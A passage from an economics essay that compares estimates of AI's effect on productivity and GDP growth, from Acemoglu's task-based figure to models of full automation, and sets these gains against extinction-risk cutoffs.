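A level gain need not be small. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, worked out its size for an extreme case, in which machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Call the output of those tasks *Y*₁ and the output of all other tasks *Y*₀. Total output *Y* combines them:

$$Y^{-\rho} = a_0 Y_0^{-\rho} + a_1 Y_1^{-\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

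The weights *a*₀ and *a*₁ reflect how important each group of tasks is, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, ρ is positive, so the term for a group shrinks as its output grows. In competitive markets, each group's share of GDP equals its share of the right-hand side. Let *s* be the share of the tasks that AI takes over. When *Y*₁ becomes infinite, its term vanishes and leaves a fraction 1 − *s* of the original sum:

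$$Y_{\text{new}}^{-\rho} = (1-s)\,Y^{-\rho} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{Y_{\text{new}}}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so at σ = 0.5, where the exponent is 1, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Similarly, if a driver could instantly cross a stretch of road that takes up 2 percent of the travel time, the average speed of the journey would rise by about 2 percent. At σ = 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti prefer, the GDP gain is only 0.9 percent.

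Their more speculative example is cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and they suppose that half of this pays for cognitive tasks, so *s* is one-third. GDP then rises by 50 percent at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.3 they give a gain of 18 percent, which justifies an extinction risk of up to 2.3 percent under log utility and 1.2 percent at γ = 2. But the formula gives 19 percent, which raises the first cutoff to 2.4 percent and leaves the second at 1.2 percent.

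| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive labour | Cutoff for cognitive labour, γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 50% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 238% | 14.8% | 5.1% |

At σ = 1 or above, the gain is infinite. Jones's latest journal article, as Conversable Economist describes it, uses a starker example in which AI takes over half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent, which is the formula's result when σ is 0.2.

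These gains are smaller than they sound, even though the benchmark assumes they arrive on the first day. At σ = 0.3, a planner would accept less extinction risk in exchange for a machine that does all cognitive work instantly and for free than for a lasting rise in growth from 2 to 3 percent. The cutoffs for that rise in growth are 6.7 percent under log utility and 1.5 percent at γ = 2.

The strongest evidence for a low σ comes from computers. The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50 million times since the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti found that the share of US business income that goes to information technology fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper.

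However, the formula assumes that everyone who used to do the cognitive work stays idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be 48 percent instead of 19 percent. The cutoffs would rise to 5.3 percent under log utility and 2.4 percent at γ = 2.

### How level gains can add up to faster growth

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use older inventions to explain why some boosts to growth last longer than others. The light bulb made nearly all indoor work more productive. Growth was faster while workplaces were installing bulbs and returned to normal once they all had them. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it led to further inventions. Factories that ran on belts from a central steam engine had to arrange their machines around it. Electric motors let owners redesign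 the whole building, which raised the level of productivity a second time. The microscope made research more efficient, which Baily and colleagues expect to raise growth for longer still. They argue that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope.

Ordinary growth is already a series of level gains, so such a series does not by itself speed up growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year since 1950. They also estimate that if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023, because the tasks people still did would have held back the rest of the economy.

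The 87 percent is a preliminary figure. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1, and it relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, steady automation produces 2 percent growth, and AI would have to speed up automation to raise the growth rate.

For a lasting rise in growth, automation also has to reach the last tasks. If machines became infinitely good at 95 percent of tasks and people had to do the other 5 percent forever, output at σ = 0.3 would be about 3.6 times as large. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a percent a year, well below today's growth. Their examples of tasks that people might keep for decades include caring for a confused patient with dementia at night and running a kindergarten class.

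Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) replies that such tasks may resist automation and still not be needed for growth. It argues that σ stops mattering once the bottlenecks are things like energy instead of human labour. That is correct in Jones and Tonetti's model if machines do every task, but it is harder to know in advance which human tasks growth can do without. When σ is below 1, people spend a growing share of their income on whatever remains scarce, so a task that looks marginal today could make up much of the economy later.

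AI that produces ideas could also raise growth, although this depends on how quickly ideas run out. Growth economists often write the growth rate of knowledge as

$$g_K = A \, R \, K^{\phi - 1}$$

where *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is how much AI multiplies their output, *K* is the stock of knowledge, and φ measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) works through the possibilities. If φ is 1, *K* drops out of the equation, and a single improvement in AI raises growth forever. Otherwise, growth lasts only if AI keeps improving or the research effort keeps increasing.

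Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2, which means new ideas get much harder to find as knowledge accumulates. An AI that doubled research output once would eventually increase the stock of knowledge by only 26 percent. Permanently raising the growth rate of knowledge by one percentage point would require research output, for a given stock of knowledge, to grow three percentage points a year faster. With that value of φ, a single microscope has only a level effect, like the light bulb. AI could have more than a level effect if it kept getting better at research, or if the number of AI researchers kept growing.

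Capital that can replace labour changes growth more directly. Today, building more machines raises income only up to a point, because there are only so many people to run them. If machines could do every task, output would depend on machines alone, and machines could build more of themselves. Output would then be *BK*, where *K* is now the stock of capital and *B* is how much a unit of capital produces in a year. Capital would grow at a rate equal to *B* times the share of output invested, minus the share of capital that wears out each year. Jones and Tonetti's starting economy invests 20 percent of output, loses 5 percent of its capital each year and produces 0.4 units of output per unit of capital, which gives growth of 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent. Doubling *B* to 0.8 would raise growth permanently to 11 percent. If human labour were still a bottleneck, the same doubling would bring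 only a one-time rise in income.

### Why has growth stayed near 2 percent?

The obvious objection to a lasting boost from AI is that American incomes have grown at a steady 2 percent a year, and neither electricity nor computers raised that rate. An economist who expects AI to resemble those technologies would model it as a one-time rise in income. The record is also evidence against treating AI as an exception because of its role in research. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, noted that many earlier inventions also automated parts of research, for example through better scientific instruments, without changing the long-run growth rate.

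Growth was not perfectly steady, however. Syverson writes that past general-purpose technologies, those used throughout the economy, raised yearly productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. US productivity, for instance, grew almost 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, but about half as fast in the 2010s. A boost of that size and length from AI would justify an extinction risk of 1.3 to 3.4 percent under log utility and 0.6 to 1.4 percent at γ = 2.

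Jones instead reads the record as showing that great inventions only keep growth from slowing. He told a Stanford audience in May 2026 that AI may be only the latest idea to keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer, a view he called pessimistic. Jones and Tonetti's estimate for 1950 to 2023 supports this reading, since it implies that growth would have collapsed if automation had stopped. Neither reading rules out a different effect on growth if machines learn to do every task, because no earlier technology came close to that. Jones himself considers it "distinctly possible" that growth will speed up.

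If AI only keeps growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise fall to 1 percent, growth will be no higher after AI arrives than before. The planner would still accept a 7.1 percent risk of extinction for this AI under log utility, and a 2.6 percent risk at γ = 2.

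## Where do estimates of under one percent in ten years come from?

The smallest gain discussed so far, 0.66 percent over a decade, comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025). Acemoglu estimated what fraction of the economy's work AI will affect and multiplied it by how much cheaper AI will make that work. The inputs come from published studies, so readers can check the result by hand or recalculate it using other studies.

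### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting that turns savings on single tasks into a gain in TFP for the whole economy:

$$\text{TFP gain} \approx \text{GDP share of the affected tasks} \times \text{average cost saving on those tasks}$$

Suppose firms spend 1 percent of GDP on processing invoices, and new software cuts that cost by 20 percent. The economy can now produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer resources and use the freed workers and machines to make something else, so TFP rises by about 0.2 percent. A task's share of GDP is the right weight because firms in competitive markets spend on each task roughly what it is worth to them.

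Even a tool that did its task at no cost would add little to GDP if the task were a small part of it, as with the infinitely productive software in Jones and Tonetti's example. But the theorem is accurate only for small changes, because a task's share of GDP shifts once the task becomes much cheaper.

### Acemoglu's four inputs

The first input is exposure, the share of the economy's work that AI could speed up substantially. Acemoglu took it from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers rated work tasks by whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could greatly cut the time they take. Exposed tasks account for 19.9 percent of GDP.

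Some exposed tasks aren't worth automating because an AI system can cost more than the wages it saves. Svanberg and colleagues studied this in 2024 for computer vision, software that interprets images, and found that US firms would gain from automating only 23 percent of the exposed tasks. Acemoglu applied that share to AI in general, which leaves tasks that account for 4.6 percent of GDP.

For the saving on each task, he averaged two experiments. Noy and Zhang had found a gain of 40 percent when professionals wrote documents with ChatGPT, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found 14 percent among customer service staff with an AI assistant. The average is 27 percent. This is a saving on labour only, and labour makes up about 57 percent of the cost of exposed tasks, so the total cost of a task falls by about 15 percent. The whole calculation is then

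$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.0070$$

or 0.7 percent over ten years. Acemoglu's first draft gave 0.71 percent. The published article gives 0.66 percent, which fits a labour share of about 0.53 if the other inputs stayed the same.

These figures are easy to misread by a factor of ten. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that an extra 0.71 percentage points a year would be plausible, but that Acemoglu meant 0.71 percent over the decade, or 0.07 points a year.

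Acemoglu then argued that even 0.66 percent could be too high, because the early experiments covered work that is easy for AI to learn. A customer's problem, for example, is either solved or not, so a system can learn from the outcome. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and no objective measure shows whether it was right. Allowing for such tasks lowers the estimated gain to 0.53 percent. This cut would follow if, say, 27 percent of the affected work were hard to learn and AI saved only a quarter as much on that work as on the rest.

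GDP rises by more than TFP, because firms that become more productive also invest more. If capital grows in step with output, the GDP gain equals the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. Dividing TFP gains of 0.53 and 0.66 percent by a labour share of 0.57 gives GDP gains of 0.93 and 1.16 percent. The upper end of Acemoglu's range, about 1.6 percent, requires a stronger investment boom. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the range as 1.1 to 1.6 percent.

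### A tenfold larger answer from the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different values into Acemoglu's formula and got 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two papers to show how much the forecast depends on the inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
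|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Labour cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

Exposure matters most, since changing that input alone would triple Acemoglu's estimate, to 2.1 percent. Aghion and Bunel's case is also weakest on this input. Their 60 percent comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that looked at the abilities jobs require instead of at separate tasks. A job can depend heavily on abilities that AI has and still contain many tasks that AI can't do, so the figure probably overstates how much work AI could speed up. Aghion and Bunel also had to assume that the exposed share of GDP would be similar. A task-based study they cite, by Gmyrek and colleagues, found 18.5 percent for advanced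 countries, close to Acemoglu's figure.

Their argument about which tasks are worth automating is stronger. The 23 percent holds at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI never gets cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues themselves estimated how the share would grow if costs fell. Computing costs have fallen by about 22 percent a year, and at that pace about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent. Aghion and Bunel add that computer vision has improved more slowly than AI for speech and handwriting, so the share for AI in general could grow faster.

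Aghion and Bunel's estimate of savings per task differs from Acemoglu's because of two choices. They included an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was too narrowly defined. They also used 25 percent for customer service, because the gain there grew from 14 percent in the first month to about 25 percent after three months.

The lowest and highest values they found in the literature give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They also made an estimate from past technology booms, without using tasks. Productivity growth in Europe was 1.3 points higher during the spread of electricity in the 1920s than before the First World War, and US growth was 0.8 points higher during the computer boom than in the decade before. If AI repeated either episode, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year for a decade. They expect such a boost to end once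 the whole economy has adopted AI, and in both past cases growth afterwards fell below its earlier rate.

### Adding industries and adoption

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, start from the same task data but calculate the gain industry by industry. They account for how quickly firms adopt AI and how industries depend on one another (OECD Ecoscope, *Miracle or myth?*, 2024). In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimate the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP a year, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity (output per hour of work).

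Their later estimates are somewhat higher. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), a review, puts the gain in the United States at 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (also 2025) projects 0.4 to 1.3 points of annual labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, which have large finance and technology industries and adopt AI quickly. The projected gains in several other G7 countries are up to 50 percent smaller, so a forecast for the United States is a poor guide to gains for the whole world, whose survival is at stake in models that weigh growth against extinction risk.

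The newest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 US industries and estimates gains of up to 0.9 percentage points of TFP a year. It also accounts for the Baumol effect, in which slowly improving industries hold back the rest, as hard-to-automate tasks do in Jones and Tonetti's model.

### Estimates from records of real use

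All these forecasts infer AI's effect from ratings of what it could do and a handful of experiments. The AI company Anthropic has records of what people do with its model, Claude. For Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, published in November 2025, researchers sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional with and without AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would take about 90 minutes without AI, and AI cut that time by about 80 percent.

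They matched the conversations to a standard list of occupational tasks, weighted each task by the wages paid for it, and counted tasks missing from the sample as zero. If the whole economy adopts AI over ten years, Hulten's theorem then implies that annual growth rises by 1.8 percentage points for labour productivity and 1.1 points for TFP.

That is about 15 times Acemoglu's figure, but for a different reason from Aghion and Bunel's. An 80 percent time saving makes a task five times as fast. Anthropic's researchers count the gain as the logarithm of that speed-up, 1.61, while Acemoglu uses the percentage saving, which would be 0.8. If every speed-up were fivefold, 1.8 points a year would mean that AI speeds up only about 11 percent of paid work. That share is 2.4 times Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, while the gain per task is six times his 27 percent.

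The time savings are therefore the input most open to doubt, and Claude estimated them itself. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, only slightly below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But the conversations don't show how long people spend afterwards checking and correcting the work, and controlled experiments have usually found savings well below 80 percent. Anthropic lists results of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and one experiment that found no saving.

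In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and a million records from businesses that had built Claude into their own software. Both samples again gave 1.8 points a year. The researchers then multiplied each time saving by how often Claude succeeded at the task, which lowered the result to 1.2 points for conversations and 1.0 for business use. They also accounted for tasks within a job that can't easily replace one another. A teacher who plans lessons faster, for example, still spends as many hours in class. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between a worker's tasks, the gain was 0.7 to 0.9 points, or 0.6 to 0.8 with the adjustment for failures included.

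The choice of which tasks to count is less visible than either correction but has a larger effect. The researchers counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations, a threshold they chose because it reproduced their earlier result. When they included every task that appeared at least 15 times, the gain was about 5 points a year. A task that people brought to Claude only 15 times may be one that AI does well but few have tried, or one where it rarely helps, and the records don't show which.

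### The estimates side by side

Haskel and Corrado call this family of methods task accounting, and note that published forecasts for labour productivity run from 0.12 to 3.5 points a year. Part of that spread comes from units, because a TFP gain becomes a larger number when expressed as labour productivity or GDP. The table converts each estimate to TFP by multiplying labour productivity and GDP figures by 0.6, roughly labour's share of income. For Penn Wharton's projection, it uses the yearly peak listed by Apollo Academy (2026).

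| Estimate | Published figure | TFP, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, with hard-to-learn tasks | 0.53% TFP in ten years | 0.05 |
| Acemoglu, main estimate | 0.66% TFP in ten years | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 1.5% GDP by 2035 | 0.1–0.2 at the peak |
| *Miracle or Myth?*, 2024 | 0.25–0.6 points of TFP a year | 0.25–0.6 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025 review | 0.3–0.7 points of TFP a year | 0.3–0.7 |
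| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025, G7 | 0.4–1.3 points of labour productivity a year | 0.2–0.8 |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% GDP in ten years | 0.4 |
| Anthropic, 2026, with failures and bottlenecks | 0.6–0.8 points of labour productivity a year | 0.4–0.5 |
| Anthropic, 2026, with failures only | 1.0–1.2 points of labour productivity a year | 0.6–0.7 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68 points of TFP a year | 0.7 |
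| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | up to 0.9 points of TFP a year | up to 0.9 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 1.8 points of labour productivity a year | 1.1 |

Converted to a common unit, most estimates fall between 0.2 and 0.9 points a year, and Acemoglu's is well below the rest. A method based on firms' investment in software, data and research, rather than on counting tasks, gives a similar result. MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, which announces a lecture by Haskel, reports an estimate of up to 1 point of labour productivity a year in the United States, or about 0.6 points of TFP, and 0.3 points in Europe.

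Economists who use these forecasts in longer-run models have to choose among them. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* models both extremes. In one scenario, AI resembles earlier information technology, and income per person grows about 2.1 percent a year from mid-century. In the other, it resembles an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1 percent in 2100. Without AI, growth would slow to 1.8 percent by then.

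### What the arithmetic leaves out

Hulten's theorem doesn't explain why Acemoglu's figure is small. When tasks can't easily replace one another, the theorem tends to overstate large gains. Suppose AI did all the cognitive work in Jones and Tonetti's example, a third of GDP, five times as fast. With logarithmic gains, as in Anthropic's calculation, the theorem gives a 71 percent rise in output, compared with 18 percent under Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Acemoglu's savings are 15 percent on a twentieth of the economy, and for gains that small the error is negligible.

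The estimate is small because of the inputs and because Acemoglu left out some gains. His model has four ways for AI to raise productivity. It can take over tasks from people, help people with the tasks they keep, improve machines at work they already do, and create new tasks and products. The 0.66 percent estimate includes only the first two. Acemoglu left out better machines because he argued that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. That was a reasonable description of chatbots in 2023, but it fits less well now that the same underlying technology also helps to control robots and vehicles.

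Acemoglu left out new products partly because some may do harm, such as algorithms that manipulate people online. In an illustration based on research into social media, such products raise GDP by 2 percent and lower welfare by 0.72 percent. Growth-versus-risk models treat all consumption as good, so they would count these products as a benefit. But leaving out new products could matter a lot, because if they added 2 percent to GDP and were as useful as other products, they would add more than all the cost savings in his calculation.

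Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out AI that speeds up research, because he doubted that it would bring large advances within ten years. Aghion and Bunel left it out too, although they expect it to raise growth permanently, so they call their estimate a possible lower bound. But they add that a few large firms control the data and computing power that AI needs, and that weak competition could keep newcomers out and slow growth, as they think happened after the computer boom.

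Lastly, the inputs are old. The experiments behind the 27 percent used systems from 2023 or earlier, and the exposure ratings date from 2023. Keeping these inputs fixed in a forecast for 2024 to 2034 means assuming that AI does not improve over the decade.

### Acemoglu's defence

In May 2026, Digital Today reported that Acemoglu's view had changed little in two years, and that he pointed to the lack of any clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs. Hemmadi (2026), in *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*, quotes him rejecting predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation will come within a few years. Employment data are a weak test of a productivity forecast, though, since AI can make workers faster without replacing them.

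His main argument is that adoption takes time. In an essay of July 2026, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he accepts that AI does impressive work in programming and radiology, but mostly in laboratory settings with clearly defined tasks. He argues that automating a whole job takes reliability that AI doesn't yet have, and that organisations must change how they work before they benefit. His example is the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which reached 95 percent accuracy in 1997. Consumers still gained almost nothing from speech recognition for the next twenty years, because of a corporate takeover, poor choices about the market and compatibility problems.

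Evidence from the Federal Reserve partly supports him. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI's effect on overall productivity growth has been small so far and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They also found that adoption is growing rapidly among firms and consumers, which did not happen with speech recognition. A slow start is compatible with every estimate in the table, since even the larger ones are averages over a decade.

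In the July essay, Acemoglu also expects AI to be able to replace people fully in less than 5 percent of work within ten years. His original calculation used a similar share, 4.6 percent, but for tasks that AI only made cheaper, with a labour saving of 27 percent. If AI replaced people completely in tasks worth 5 percent of GDP, it would save all of the labour cost, and TFP would rise by up to 0.05 × 0.57, or 2.9 percent, less the cost of running the AI. The upper limit of his 2026 figure therefore allows a gain about four times the published one, before counting any work that AI merely speeds up.

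In October 2026 he shifted his argument from how capable AI is to how well it fits jobs. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he wrote that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities", but that the companies may be building "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. If so, AI could be powerful and still a poor fit for most jobs, which would keep the savings per task low.

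### The formula with inputs for 2026

Recent evidence can replace three of Acemoglu's four inputs. For exposure, if the average speed-up is fivefold, Anthropic's result of about 5 points a year implies that people already use AI for tasks that make up about 31 percent of paid work, counting even rarely observed tasks. For the share worth automating, the 80 percent that Svanberg and colleagues calculated for fast-falling costs is optimistic, and 50 percent is more cautious. For labour savings, multiplying Claude's 80 percent by two-thirds, the share of its gain that remains after failures, gives 53 percent. The fourth input, the labour share, stays at 0.57.

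| Inputs | Exposed | Worth automating | Labour saving | TFP in ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Only exposure updated | 31% | 23% | 27% | 1.1% | 0.11 |
| Only labour saving updated | 19.9% | 23% | 53% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| Only AI costs updated | 19.9% | 80% | 27% | 2.5% | 0.25 |
| Cautious update | 31% | 50% | 27% | 2.4% | 0.24 |
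| All three updated | 31% | 80% | 53% | 7.5% | 0.75 |
| All three, with 60% exposure | 60% | 80% | 53% | 14.5% | 1.45 |

Falling costs make the largest difference of any single change and require the least speculation about what AI will be able to do. The cautious update more than triples Acemoglu's estimate while keeping his figure for savings per task. Updating all three inputs gives about ten times his estimate, close to Aghion and Bunel's 2024 result, although it assumes half their exposure. The full update implies a one-time gain slightly larger than the 7 percent for which the benchmark planner with log utility accepts a 0.9 percent risk of extinction.

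These updates could be too high, because the records show a task as covered even if AI helps with only some instances of it. They could also be too low, because the records come from 2025 models and AI has improved considerably since then. In addition, tasks that people already do with AI are presumably worth doing with it, so applying the 80 percent to them may count the cost obstacle twice, which would make the updates too low.

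This formula cannot produce 10 percent growth every year, whatever the inputs. Suppose AI could do every task in the economy, every task were worth automating, and the labour saving were 100 percent. TFP would then rise by labour's whole share of costs, 57 percent, and with the matching investment GDP would double. Spread over ten years, that adds about 7 points to yearly growth, slightly less than the 8 points in Jones's assumption, and the boost would last only for that decade. Hulten's theorem is not reliable for changes that large, so the figure is only a rough ceiling.

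Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a fuller model that includes innovation. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030, within the range of the task-based estimates. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows 15 percent a year.

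## Which assumptions make full automation produce growth of 20 to 30 percent a year?

Hulten's formula gives at most roughly a doubling of GDP because it counts only what AI saves on work that people do today. Forecasts of 20 or 30 percent growth a year come from models in which AI replaces human labor, the one input that an economy can't make more of. A country can turn this year's output into factories and chips, but not into workers. If machines could do every task, it could build its workforce too. Growth would then depend on how fast machines can build more machines, and on how fast AI can improve them through research.

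### Machines that build machines

Growth through machine-building needs no new ideas. It follows the rule already given for Jones and Tonetti's fully automated economy:

$$g = s \times \frac{Y}{K} - \delta$$

Here *s* is the saving rate, *Y/K* is yearly output per unit of capital, and δ is depreciation.

If machines do all the work, an economy with 20 percent saving, a third of a unit of output per unit of capital and 5 percent depreciation grows at 0.2 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 1.7 percent a year, which is slower than the United States grows now. With 50 percent saving, 0.7 units of output per unit of capital and the same depreciation, it grows at 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05, or 30 percent a year.

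| Saving rate | *Y/K* = 0.33 | *Y/K* = 0.5 | *Y/K* = 0.7 | *Y/K* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 5% | 9% | 15% |
| 35% | 6.7% | 12.5% | 19.5% | 30% |
| 50% | 11.7% | 20% | 30% | 45% |

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, interprets *Y/K* in this case as the number of machines a machine can build in a year. If that number rises over time, growth doesn't settle at a fixed rate. If machines become 2 percent more productive every year, the economy that starts at 30 percent growth reaches 38 percent after ten years and almost 60 percent after thirty. The economy that starts at 1.7 percent reaches 7 percent after thirty years and 20 percent after about 66. A growth-versus-risk model with 30 percent growth forever therefore assumes that machines replace all human workers and then stop improving.

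People might save less if they became this rich. Trammell and Korinek show that this can't cancel the acceleration if risk aversion stays constant as consumption rises.

### What does it cost to replace a worker?

In 2019 the United States produced $20 trillion of output with $70 trillion of capital, or 29 cents per dollar of capital. Capital earned about a third of that output, so the same capital without workers would produce roughly 10 cents per dollar, too little to cover depreciation. Fast growth therefore requires machines that produce far more per dollar than today's.

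Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated how much more from the price of computing. They call growth explosive if world output rises at least 30 percent above its previous peak within a year. In their model, AI workers and ordinary capital produce output together, savings pay for both, and technology stands still. Growth passes 30 percent if the cost *c* of an AI system that does one average American worker's job satisfies

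$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

One estimate puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which would cost $15,000 to match at 2023 chip prices. At that price, a dollar of capital would produce about $1.50 a year, five times as much as in 2019. The economy could then grow by 20 to 30 percent a year while saving only 20 percent of its output, which is normal for a Western country.

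This calculation is too favourable. It leaves out depreciation, although the $15,000 figure assumes chips that last three years. Erdil and Besiroglu note that depreciation of 30 percent a year would double the required saving rate to 40 percent. The $15,000 is also the cost of an AI worker for one year, but the formula requires the price of a worker that lasts. On their figures for a chip and its electricity, a machine equal to one brain costs about $37,500 and works for three years. The required saving rate is then about two-thirds, well above the highest rates in East Asia.

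Chip prices, however, have since fallen. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years. At that pace, the $37,500 would fall to about $16,000 by late 2026, and the required saving rate would be a little under 40 percent.

Two other inputs could undo the result. If the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which is within the range of expert estimates, the cost rises from $15,000 to $150,000, and growth at a 20 percent saving rate is 6 percent. The estimate also covers only the cost of computation. An industrial welding robot costs around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth at a 20 percent saving rate would be about 7 percent. With that added cost, 30 percent growth would take a saving rate of 83 percent, even if equipment never wore out. Erdil and Besiroglu expect robots to get cheaper as factories build more of them,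 but list their cost as an open question.

They also concede part of an objection that matters for the benchmark because it measures growth in consumption per person. If the world's population doubled, output might double too without making anyone richer. Similarly, a larger machine workforce may make more of the existing goods without making people 30 percent richer every year. They reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the rich would multiply output many times over and require no new technology.

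### Where do 18 percent and 20 to 30 percent come from?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, let households choose how much to save. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can perform every task humans can. Once it arrives, growth settles at

$$g = \frac{Y/K - \delta - \rho}{\gamma} = \frac{0.5 - 0.1 - 0.04}{2} = 0.18$$

where ρ is how much people discount the future each year and γ is risk aversion. A unit of capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation, and people need only 4 percent to make up for waiting, so they postpone a great deal of consumption. To grow at 18 percent they have to save 56 percent of output, since 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18.

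The γ in this formula also sets the benchmark planner's tolerance for risk, so changing it affects both growth and the cutoff for acceptable risk. With Korinek and Suh's other numbers, growth would be 36 percent a year at γ = 1, 18 percent at γ = 2 and 12 percent at γ = 3. If consumption grew at those rates from today's level, the benchmark's cutoffs would be 71, 5.8 and 2 percent. Log utility (γ = 1) raises the acceptable risk both because the planner values high consumption more and because people save more, which speeds up growth.

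The same economy grows at only 2 percent a year in Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario. In both scenarios they rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. If the human brain has limits, the ranking has an end, and automation eventually reaches it. If the ranking goes on forever and automation removes 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, some always remain. Growth is then the yearly rate of automation divided by 1 − σ, which is 2 percent at Korinek and Suh's σ of 0.5. An economy that never finished automating would have to automate 9 percent of the remaining tasks every year to match the 18 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the yearly rate of automation in American businesses has been 1.7 percent since 1950.

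Without further investment in machines, full automation gives output only a one-time boost. When Korinek and Suh hold the supply of machines fixed and equal to the supply of labour, automating everything doubles output. With ten times as many machines as workers, output rises elevenfold and then stops growing.

Growiec and Prettner take their 20 to 30 percent a year from the historical pace of Moore's Law, the long-running improvement in computer chips. In their framework, production combines hardware, which acts on the physical world, with software, which supplies the instructions, and neither can replace the other. Today most of the software is human thinking, which grows only with population and skill. Once programs can do all the thinking, software grows along with the chips that run it, and output becomes proportional to hardware. The economy then grows as fast as people or machines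 can accumulate computers and robots, which Growiec and Prettner assume happens at the pace of Moore's Law.

The 20 to 30 percent figure is approximate. Moore's Law, usually stated as a doubling every 18 months to two years, implies growth of 41 to 59 percent a year. The figure is closer to the growth in computing per dollar, which is about 32 percent a year if prices halve every two and a half years. The economist Robin Hanson used similar reasoning in 2001 and got growth on the order of 40 percent.

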